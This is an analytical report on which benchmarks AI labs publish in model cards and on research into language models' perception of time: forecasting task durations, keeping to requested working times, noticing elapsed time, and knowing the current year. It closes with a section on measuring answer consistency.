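*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone who reports an evaluation should also use a template to report who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. A lab could add this information to an existing model card.

To see how much of this was already common, they scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for nothing, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one:

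| What the report should cover | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they did it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

The two lowest scores are on the questions a sceptical reader would ask first. Scores also varied within a company, with the averages for four Google documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a lab could score well by describing a poor test in detail.

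One item in the template is whether and when the evaluators will repeat the evaluation, which bears directly on vanishing tests. Anthropic's sentence about GPQA Diamond is a small example of an answer, and a similar sentence for each of the other 20 tests would have taken less than a page.

### Rules, habits and commercial choice

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps the subjects of biology and automated AI research in all three 2026 cards compared here, but it can't guarantee that the tests still work. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the July card, Mowshowitz complains that the autonomy tests are completely saturated and that Anthropic now relies on impressions instead. Anthropic would probably have dropped an ordinary benchmark that was this saturated.

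Neither Anthropic nor any legislature has such a rule for ordinary abilities, and a stated intention to keep using a test does little to keep it in later cards. In June, Anthropic introduced a 294-task test of financial analysis and promised to keep its scale fixed "in future releases" so that scores would remain comparable, but neither of the next two cards has a heading for it.

Some tests stay in cards out of habit. Anthropic reported an older finance test in June purely for continuity, and SWE-bench Verified stayed in use for months after OpenAI criticized it. But habit is evidently weak, since one lab dropped 21 tests in twelve weeks.

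That leaves the lab's own judgement about which results are worth publishing. Saturation is the best-supported reason for dropping a test, since it fits about half of the 21 departures and is the only reason Anthropic stated outright. Commercial use seems to matter most in decisions to add one. Nearly all of the new tests resemble paid work or research, and outsiders run several of them on every major model. No rule required Anthropic to keep the chart, floor-plan and vending machine tests, or to explain why it removed them.

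## Time perception: what has been measured outside the cards

None of the cards compared above tests whether a model can keep track of time, but researchers outside the largest labs have been testing this since 2025. Their results seem to conflict. Some found that models expect to need far more time than they use, others that models budget too little, and one study found agents almost exactly right about time already spent. Part of the confusion is that "time-aware" can mean several things, which Peike Li sorts by time scale in a blog post:

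| Ability | Time scale | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting at the right moment in live speech or video | Fractions of a second to seconds | An assistant agrees to count push-ups, then stays silent |
| Tracking time during a task | Minutes to days | An agent told to work for an hour stops after ten minutes |
| Knowing how old its knowledge is | Months to years | A model takes this year's news for satire |

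Reasoning about dates is a separate skill from tracking elapsed time. A model can work out from the question alone that 9 June is 98 days after 3 March, and the answer is the same whenever someone asks. Many benchmarks test this skill, but a model could get full marks on them and still be unable to tell whether four seconds or four hours had passed since the last message. *Static Models, Dynamic World* (2026), a survey of the field, also distinguishes questions a model can answer by reasoning from questions whose answers go out of date.

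### Speaking at the right moment

Most voice assistants take turns with the user. Separate software detects when the user has stopped speaking, then the model answers and receives no new input until it has finished. The input contains no record of long silences.

Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, from May 2026, describes a research model that works in "micro-turns" of 200 milliseconds. In each one, the model takes in 200 milliseconds of sound and video and produces 200 milliseconds of output, which can be silence. Input and output go into a single sequence of tokens, so pauses take up room in it. A minute of silence fills 300 micro-turns, and the model could in principle measure elapsed time by counting them. A second model does slower work, such as web searches, in the background.

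The lab wrote two tests for this model:

- **TimeSpeak** checks whether the model starts speaking at times the user has set. In one example, the user wants a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds.
- **CueSpeak** checks whether the model speaks up when something in the conversation calls for it. In one example, the user wants the correct word whenever they slip into another language.

Each question has one expected response and a window of time for it. Another language model grades the responses, and a correct response outside the window gets no credit. Thinking Machines' model scored 64.7% on TimeSpeak and 81.7% on CueSpeak. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, at its minimal reasoning setting, scored 4.3% and 2.9%.

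Thinking Machines designed both tests around what its own model was built to do, and it chose the setting for its competitor. It reports that every other model it tried did about the same or worse, including models set to reason for longer, but it gives no scores for them. Turn-taking may matter more than the setting. If GPT-realtime-2 can speak only after the user does, it would fail to give a reminder four seconds later even if it tracked the time correctly. CueSpeak is even harder for such a model, because full marks require talking while the user is talking. The low scores are good evidence that the product can't do these jobs, but weak evidence of how well the model tracks time.

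Results on FD-bench 1.5, an existing benchmark that covers interruptions, background speech and similar situations, give some support to the claim that Thinking Machines' new model is more responsive. It averaged 77.8, against 54.3 for the next best model. The benchmark doesn't test time intervals. Thinking Machines also warns that very long sessions still need work, so success over a few seconds may not carry over to several hours.

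### Forecasting how long a task will take

A model that writes code or text usually gets no information about how fast it is running. That speed can vary with the hardware, the server load and the speed the customer has paid for.

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. The tasks included writing code, summarising and answering questions, and took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's 3.6 times. The overestimate of four to seven times reported in the abstract describes only these two OpenAI models. The two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically underestimated, and their guesses did not correlate significantly with the real times.

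Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task labelled as harder was quicker. For example, writing a certain kind of memory cache was labelled hard and took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled medium took 10.1. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of these 11 pairs, which suggests it was judging by apparent difficulty. The other three models got five or six right, about what guessing would give. This evidence is weak, however, because if all four had been guessing, the chance of at least one doing as badly as GPT-5 would still be roughly 12%.

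Both OpenAI models are old by late 2026, and the tasks were short. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on longer tasks. The paper came out in October, after an August blog post with preliminary results.

### Why a good average can mislead

The August post, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, includes an experiment on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Before starting, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had to estimate how many minutes they would need.

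Opus appears to predict how long it will take much better than GPT-5.5 does. On average, Opus predicted 99 minutes and took 85, an overestimate of 16%. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes and took 17.5, so its prediction was about four times the actual time.

But an agent that always gave the same number would also look good if its runs averaged close to that number. To check for this, the researchers plotted each forecast against the actual runtime on logarithmic scales and measured the slope of the best-fitting line. A slope of 1 means that forecasts rise in proportion to runtime, and a slope of 0 means that they don't rise at all. The slope was 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5, so for a task ten times as long, Opus's forecast was only about 1.7 times as long (10 to the power of 0.24) and GPT-5.5's about 1.5 times.

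The last two rows below show estimates, based on these slopes, of what each agent would have predicted for its shortest and longest runs. They are approximate because they rest on the assumption that each line passes through the agent's averages.

| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 99 min | 72 min |
| Average runtime | 85 min | 17.5 min |
| Forecast divided by runtime | 1.16 | 4.12 |
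| Slope | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Shortest and longest run | 10 and 177 min | 5 and 38 min |
| Estimated forecast for the shortest run | about 59 min | about 57 min |
| Estimated forecast for the longest run | about 118 min | about 83 min |

Both agents in effect guessed one to two hours for every program. Opus's guess was about six times too long for its shortest run and a third too short for its longest, and the errors largely cancelled out. Opus looked accurate because it worked for longer than GPT-5.5, so its runtimes happened to be closer to its usual guess. On programs that Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its guesses were about as far off as GPT-5.5's.

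This flat guess didn't appear in the October study, which covers 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks (the August version had 235). The slopes were 0.89 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.12 for GPT-6 Astra, close to the ideal of 1. This may be partly because the models are newer and partly because the tasks are much more varied, from single science questions to research projects that take hours. An agent can see that a research project will take longer than a quiz question without being able to tell which of two programs will take longer to rebuild.

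The forecasts were still off by a typical factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and most were too high. For a ten-minute task, an error of Fable's size means predicting either 26 minutes or about four.

### Budgets that aren't in minutes

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found the opposite bias. They recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed each run and had the model, at every turn, either give a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible. The tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, looking up facts, fixing software bugs and managing a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges were too low more often than too high.

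The models estimated tokens in three of the four tasks, and money, storage space and simulated weeks in the warehouse task, so none of these budgets was in real minutes. The models and tasks also differed from AgentTime's. Lin and colleagues found the same optimism in estimates made at the start of a task, so asking partway through probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

The units seem a likelier explanation. Models are trained on a lot of text about how long people take to do things, and might apply those times to themselves. There is no comparable body of text about how many tokens tasks take. In one preliminary AgentTime experiment, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would itself, so it made some allowance for its own speed, though perhaps too little. Either way, the two studies together give no reason to think models generally underestimate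 or overestimate what they will need.

BAGEN also reports that, on runs that ended in failure, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even with warnings this late, stopping a run as soon as the model rated the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

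### Estimating time already spent

Estimating how long a task took should be easier than predicting how long it will take, if the model has some evidence of the elapsed time. One possible clue is the amount of text it has written. A model that knew it produced 50 tokens a second could estimate that a 3,000-token answer took about a minute.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) call this the Token-Time Hypothesis in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*. They showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. Without further help, the models were right between 67% and 92% of the time. But the prompt told them that one model had written both replies at a constant speed, so they only had to identify the longer reply. The result therefore doesn't show that models can sense how long their own work has taken.

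A harder version of the test listed the token counts and gave the longer reply a shorter time in the log, so the shorter reply was now the correct answer. Two small models still mostly chose the longer reply and got only 13% and 16% right. Two models trained to reason at length answered according to the log and got at least 94% right.

The models Garikaparthi tested had no log to consult when asked how long their own work had taken. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken about 8. It underestimated longer tasks with tools, giving 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes.

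Ofengenden and Andriushchenko got a very different result, apparently because their agents had more evidence. They asked each agent how long its own finished run had taken, using runs of 23 tasks. When the agents had a tool that returned the elapsed time, their answers were almost exact. The answers changed little when only the tool was removed, because the rest of the session contained other clues, such as timestamps in logs and the durations of earlier commands.

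The estimates became much worse once the researchers deleted those clues. Sol's typical miss rose from 7% to a factor of 5.4, and Fable and Astra missed by a factor of about 2.6. Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 replies until the researchers asked again. Much of the error came from short science questions. Without those, the typical misses were factors of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra, so the agents could still make a rough estimate from the work itself.

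The two studies are therefore compatible. Models judge their own elapsed time poorly when unaided but can read it well from a record. People also do much better with a watch, and for many purposes an agent only needs to be able to check a clock.

### Using the time

An agent also has to check the time at the right moment. In one AgentTime run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a difficult question. It thought for ten minutes before checking the time "so I can pace this against the 1.25-minute window", and answered after 15 minutes. It had started counting only when it first checked the time.

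In the study's main experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. All of the agents could check the time. Each attempted every task at three different lengths, the longest typically 16 times the shortest:

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
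| Typical factor by which runs missed the requested time | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. The requested time affected it more on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve, but it still stopped early. On one programming contest problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. Fable ran in Claude Code and the other two in Codex, so the researchers also swapped the harnesses of Fable and Astra on some of the tasks. Most of the gap remained, so that part comes from the models.

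An agent that keeps time well doesn't necessarily use it well. Of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, Astra explicitly slept in 14 after appearing to finish, and it rechecked earlier work in 74. More time usually didn't help, since for all three agents the longest run earned the same score as the shortest on nearly two thirds of the tasks. Fable tends to stop when it has finished, which is arguably what most users would want on a multiple-choice question, but a user who asked for two more hours of improvements could reasonably object.

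The study is limited because each agent attempted each task only once per requested time, always with the same wording and at maximum reasoning effort. It cost about $93,000, and the expense kept the researchers from adding more models.

Some missed deadlines result from slow reasoning rather than poor timekeeping. *GAIA2*, a benchmark in which events continue while the agent thinks, found that models that reason heavily often miss deadlines. When the testers paused the clock while the models were thinking, the same models could solve the tasks.

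### Noticing that time matters

AgentTime tests models with direct questions about time, but in ordinary use a model often has to infer that time is relevant. If a user asks for the same share price twice, the first answer will probably still do after five seconds, but after an hour the assistant should look the price up again.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a test called TicToc from 76 such scenarios, ranging from share prices to published regulations that hardly ever change. They varied the gap before the user's last message and asked people whether the assistant should use a tool to check again or answer from the conversation. After discarding cases on which people were unsure, they compared 18 models' choices with the human judgments. Random guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, and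 with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

So a clock that made agents almost perfect in AgentTime barely helped in TicToc. The TicToc models were older, but the questions also differed. "How long did this take?" is explicitly about time, whereas answering "What's the price now?" requires a model to recognize that time has passed. Cheng and colleagues read the written reasoning of Qwen3 models and found that it mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. Timestamps made most models use tools more often, even when nothing was likely to have changed.

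A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped some reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, but few others. Training on human preferences produced large gains in every model the researchers trained, although none had more than 8 billion parameters.

Studies of deadlines found a similar weakness. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had pairs of models negotiate a job offer. They nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in real time, they often did much better if they could see how much time remained than if they were told the deadline only at the start. *Timely Machine* (2026) reports that existing models failed to adjust their reasoning to a time budget, but that one model learned to plan its time after reinforcement learning on tasks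 with such budgets. This suggests that much of the weakness comes from a lack of practice, which developers could fix with training.

### Knowing how old its knowledge is

People use a model for months or years after its training data ends. The model can judge whether its knowledge is out of date only if it has both the date the data ended and today's date. By default, models tend to treat the two as the same. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a case in which Google's Gemini found search results dated 2026 that mentioned a second Trump term. Its reasoning dismissed them as satire or an alternate reality, apparently because it treated the year as 2024.

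van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's idea of the present in two ways. They asked for the current year directly, which gives the stated year. They also had the model continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". If it prefers "was" or "were", it is treating 1960 as the past. The implied year is the first one for which the model prefers "is", "are" or "will".

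In 13 models not yet trained as assistants, the implied year was on average about 10 months from the end of the training data. An earlier method of estimating that date was off by 2.7 years. The stated year is less reliable before assistant training. Versions of the open model OLMo2 gave different years depending on how the question was worded, and settled on 2023 only after training on example conversations, in which 2023 was the most common year.

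The stated year and the implied year differed when the researchers told the model what year it was. They used a small version of OLMo2 that they had trained to expect the year in its instructions, and tried every year from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the instruction 94.6% of the time, but the implied year matched only 1.7% of the time. When told it was 1988, for example, the model gave 1988 as the current year but continued sentences as if it were 2022.

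Larger models did not reliably avoid this mismatch. The best of those tested, Qwen3.5-27B, always stated the year it had been given, but its implied year matched in only 53% of cases. For every other model, the figure was below 40%. As far as the researchers' comparison shows, nobody has published the same test for a frontier model. A mismatch in verb tense may do little harm in a long answer, but it means that a correct reply to "What year is it?" is weak evidence that the model will treat last year's events as past.

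The researchers also studied the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo2. They found a single direction that linked a year to the right verb tense, and could change the tense by swapping in the value from another year. They found no equally consistent mechanism for the year the model stated. Editing the model's weights could move either the stated year or the year implied by its verb tenses close to a chosen target, but no edit moved both.

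Models may also hold some information about when they learned something. *Fresh in Memory* describes a model trained on six datasets in sequence. A simple classifier could distinguish names in early datasets from names in late ones with about 90% accuracy, using the model's internal activity. After further training, the model could correctly report the training stage about 80% of the time. When a model learned a fact doesn't establish how old the fact is, since a developer can train a model on old documents last.

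## Whether leaving time perception out changes what the field measures

In *Time is the missing modality*, Peike Li argues that language models have read a great deal about time without ever perceiving it, much as GPT-3 could write about a sunset it had never seen. Li considers a sense of duration a kind of input, like vision, and predicts that by 2029 every frontier model card will report both. He expects that a model without a sense of duration will then seem as primitive as a text-only model does now.

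Li also says he will have been wrong if any major Western lab publishes a frontier card in 2029 with no score on TimeSpeak, CueSpeak, TicToc, the counting test RepCount, a successor to one of these, or an equivalent test. This is a demanding prediction, since a single card could refute it. He ends by predicting that the next frontier model card will have a row for time, which has probably already proved false. He calls Thinking Machines' May preview the lab's first model, so he was presumably writing before its July release, and the Anthropic and OpenAI cards of that autumn list no such test.

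Li's evidence includes a study which found that models misjudge how long their own tasks take by a factor of five to ten. That figure is for multi-step work by agents. Li makes a minor error in crediting the study to "Tan, Tan & Soatto", since Garikaparthi is its only author.

### From a row in a card to a line of research

Li writes about what models lack but doesn't say whether leaving time perception out of the cards makes the problem worse. The argument that it does is roughly that when labs report a skill, outsiders compare models on it. Developers then train for it because a low score looks bad, and benchmark builders write more tests of it because a new test of a familiar skill will find users. A skill the cards leave out doesn't get these comparisons, training or tests.

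Outside groups could start ranking models on time perception without waiting for labs to include it in their model cards. *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, a page by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, lists the nine tests in its overall index, none of which covers time perception. Six of the nine also appear, in some version, in Anthropic's documents for Fable 5.1 or 5.2. Artificial Analysis created at least one of those six, the office-work test AA-Briefcase, so in that case the lab adopted an outsider's test.

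There is good evidence that labs can still influence which coding test people use. After OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, developers adopted it, and the Center for AI Safety followed. By the end of July, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) together gave SWE-bench Pro scores for 17 different models. This is much weaker evidence that a lab can create interest in a new skill, because the field was already measuring coding.

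It is harder to show that developers train for what the cards report. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling 2 Small on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks and put coding scores first in its launch post, but it would probably have done this anyway because customers pay for code. It also trained a model to keep track of time, and wrote its own tests for this, although no model card reported this ability.

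Other labs may be doing something similar. A reader's comment under *Large Language Models Live in Time*, a post that calls for experiments on how models track time, mentions claims that developers are training some recent frontier models to understand duration better for coding work. The comment gives no source. Such training would help explain why GPT-6 Astra kept to requested working times so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is only two months older, but a general improvement in following instructions would also help explain it.

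### Many datasets, few of them popular

The best data on what benchmark builders and researchers do predates the current model cards. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues analysed 26,691 papers in 133 areas of machine learning. For each area, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if papers use all of the area's datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one.

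By 2020 the median coefficient was 0.60, which is what an area would have if its papers used four datasets 60, 25, 10 and 5 times. After adjusting for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though the trend was weaker in language research. Across all areas, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

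So researchers concentrate on a few tests, and a few wealthy institutions supply most of them. Company model cards can't have caused this, because the cards of those years contained hardly any benchmark scores. Koch and colleagues suspect that powerful institutions influence which questions researchers ask, but say that evidence for this is beyond the scope of their paper.

Another of their findings fits time perception better. In most areas, researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed from elsewhere, but they used the new ones less. Wang and colleagues published their test of time perception in June 2025, Cheng and colleagues followed later that year, and by July 2026 the field was large enough for a survey, *Static Models, Dynamic World*. Researchers didn't need model cards to include time perception before they could start this work. But each group built its own test and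 chose which models to run it on, which is one reason the results were so hard to reconcile.

What model cards leave out may also affect which version of a skill gets tested. Chen, Zheng and colleagues complain in *Perceive the Passage of Time* that existing benchmarks mostly cover reasoning about time, such as working out dates, and neglect the perception of it. A lab can ask any model date questions without running a clock, which probably explains the preference better than anything in the cards.

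A shared row in model cards would therefore help most with comparing models. If several labs ran the same test under stated conditions, readers could see whether a new model keeps time better than the last one. They can currently do this only for the few models in each study.

### Figures in seconds, minutes and hours

Labs and testers already publish plenty of figures about time, which can give the impression that someone has covered the subject:

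| Figure | Example | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a voice model replies | 0.57 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 1.18 for GPT-realtime-2, both at minimal reasoning | Thinking Machines |
| Wait before a written answer starts | 231.55 seconds for Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort | Artificial Analysis |
| Time per task | 44.1 minutes for Fable 5.2; the median for comparable models is 12.9 | Artificial Analysis |
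| Problems solved within ten hours | 60 of 69 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 60.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, on average | Thinking Machines Lab |

The last of these comes from a test of speeding up code for graphics processors. Thinking Machines Lab plots the number of problems solved against the hours elapsed and reports the area under each curve. For Opus the area is about 500 task-hours. Solving all 60 problems instantly would give 600, so Opus took about 100 minutes on average to reach each solution (the missing 100 hours divided by 60 problems). The same calculation gives about 21 minutes for Kimi. Two models with nearly equal scores can therefore differ by a factor of almost five in how long they take to reach a solution.

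This is useful to anyone waiting for the code, but in every row of the table, someone outside the model holds the stopwatch.

METR's time horizon is easier to misread, because its name suggests something about the model's own time. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in 2025. They collected software tasks of very different lengths and recorded how long skilled people took to complete them. Then they had each model attempt the tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. In a simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task is

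p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, and that task length is the headline figure.

Take a model with a horizon of two hours, and let b be 1 to keep the numbers simple. It should succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 30 minutes and on 20% of those that take eight hours. (METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this model would be 30 minutes.)

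The time horizon uses human time as a measure of difficulty. The formula doesn't include the model's own working time, so a model that finishes a two-hour task in six minutes gets the same credit as if it had taken all afternoon. The model also never has to estimate a duration or stop at a given moment.

### Thinking Machines' own cards

The developer that wrote TimeSpeak would be the most likely to include time perception in a model card. In its May post, it called interactivity an important area for research, invited others to contribute benchmarks and announced a research grant. Two months later it published its first two Inkling cards, and neither reports results for TimeSpeak, CueSpeak or any other measure of time.

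Both cards report results on the audio tests Audio MC, MMAU and VoiceBench. Inkling scored 56.6%, 77.2% and 91.4%, a little behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on each, so the company didn't report only tests it won. It left out the two tests on which it had beaten OpenAI's voice model by 60 points or more.

TimeSpeak was probably left out because it requires speech, and Inkling accepts text, images and sound but produces only text. The launch post, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), treats the interaction system as a separate preview, and OpenAI and Google also document voice models separately. Inkling's lack of speech output is a fair reason to leave out TimeSpeak, but not to leave out time perception altogether, since a lab can also test that in text.

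The second generation of Inkling models has even less to do with time perception. The November launch post for Inkling 2 Small has no heading for sound or time, and Inkling 2 Mini, released later that month, accepts only images and text, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026).

Li's forecast is more likely to come true for models that talk. But the TimeSpeak score for GPT-realtime-2 came from Thinking Machines rather than OpenAI, and the comparison table in *Native Interaction Models* (2026) has no score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. A time measure will probably appear first in the separate cards for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Audio, since users notice immediately when a spoken reminder comes late.

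### Reasons to leave it out

The availability of clocks is a good reason to give models one when testing their time perception, but not to skip the tests. Agents with a clock could report their elapsed time almost exactly, so a model with one may not need a sense of time. But the weak effect of timestamps in Cheng and colleagues' test suggests that a model also has to know when the time matters.

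Li goes further and bets that no prompt will fix the problem. He would concede if a prompting technique, with no further training, closed more than half of the gap on Cheng and colleagues' original test and someone else replicated the result. The objection he fears most is that larger and faster models will acquire a sense of time without being designed to. The difference between Sol and Astra is some evidence for this. If the objection is right, models might saturate a row for time soon after labs introduced it.

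How long a model takes to answer also depends on the server it runs on. Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.2 at 103 tokens per second, so an answer of 6,000 tokens takes about a minute. On a server running at half that speed, the same answer takes about two minutes, and a forecast that was accurate in the lab predicts only half the actual time. *Large Language Models Live in Time* notes that tokens or steps in a simulated environment might be more natural units for a model than minutes.

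This is a difficulty for a card that describes only the weights. But many scores that labs already publish also depend on the harness, and labs can handle this by naming the harness they used. When researchers swapped the harnesses of Fable and Astra, most of the gap in timekeeping remained, so timekeeping depends at least partly on the model, and a card can report it.

The commercial objection seems stronger. Labs mostly add tests that resemble paid work, and there is little sign of customers asking for a sense of time, though they do ask for speed. Thinking Machines quotes a recent frontier model card in which some users found the model too slow when they worked alongside it. A lab can respond to that complaint with faster servers, without considering whether the model can judge how long it takes. Demand for a sense of time may grow as people hand over longer jobs. Someone who gives an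 agent until 5 p.m. will want to know whether it will stop in time. Tasks cost an average of $26.54 each in Artificial Analysis' tests of Fable 5.2, so an agent that misjudges its schedule can also waste money.

### Consistency, another missing row

The standard tables miss reliability as well as time perception. A model may solve a problem once and fail it on the next attempt, and a single percentage doesn't show how often this happens. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built at Google to measure reliability. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

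The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Under the strict rule, a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 attempts succeed, four at each of its four variants. The same five models averaged 85.8% under this rule.

Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and calculated the chance that four attempts drawn at random would all be correct. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, only 5 of the 15 possible draws contain no mistake. One wrong answer therefore cuts the score for the whole family to a third, even if the other three questions are perfect. This makes small differences grow, so Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the strict measure, where it scored 63.0% and Astra scored 92.4%.

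The 85.8% figure needs careful interpretation. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every attempt, so those failures were consistent. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so everyday questions would probably produce fewer failures. Individual people correctly answered only 90.8% of the questions they tried, below the best models' single-try scores. They were not asked to repeat the test, so the results don't show that people are more consistent than the models.

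Even this benchmark leaves out time. Its pilot version had a category for arithmetic with dates, times and calendars, but none of the question families in it passed the quality checks. Those questions wouldn't have tested elapsed time anyway.

Consistency should be much easier than time perception to add to a card. Anthropic already runs most of its tests five times, so without running anything new it could publish the share of tasks that a model solved every time. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of repeated success in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. Both July Inkling cards include what appears to be a descendant of that test, Tau 3 Banking, but their tables give each model a single percentage and omit the measure of repeated success that made τ-bench unusual.

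That is a bad sign for Li's forecast, because it suggests that an ability needs more than a good test and a cheap method to get its own row in the tables. It also provides some of the best support for the argument about cards and training. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Stephan Rabanser and others, which found that agents' accuracy had improved faster than their consistency on various benchmarks. The tables report accuracy, so one would expect this result if developers train for the tables. But consistency may just be harder to improve, and the study can't separate the two explanations.
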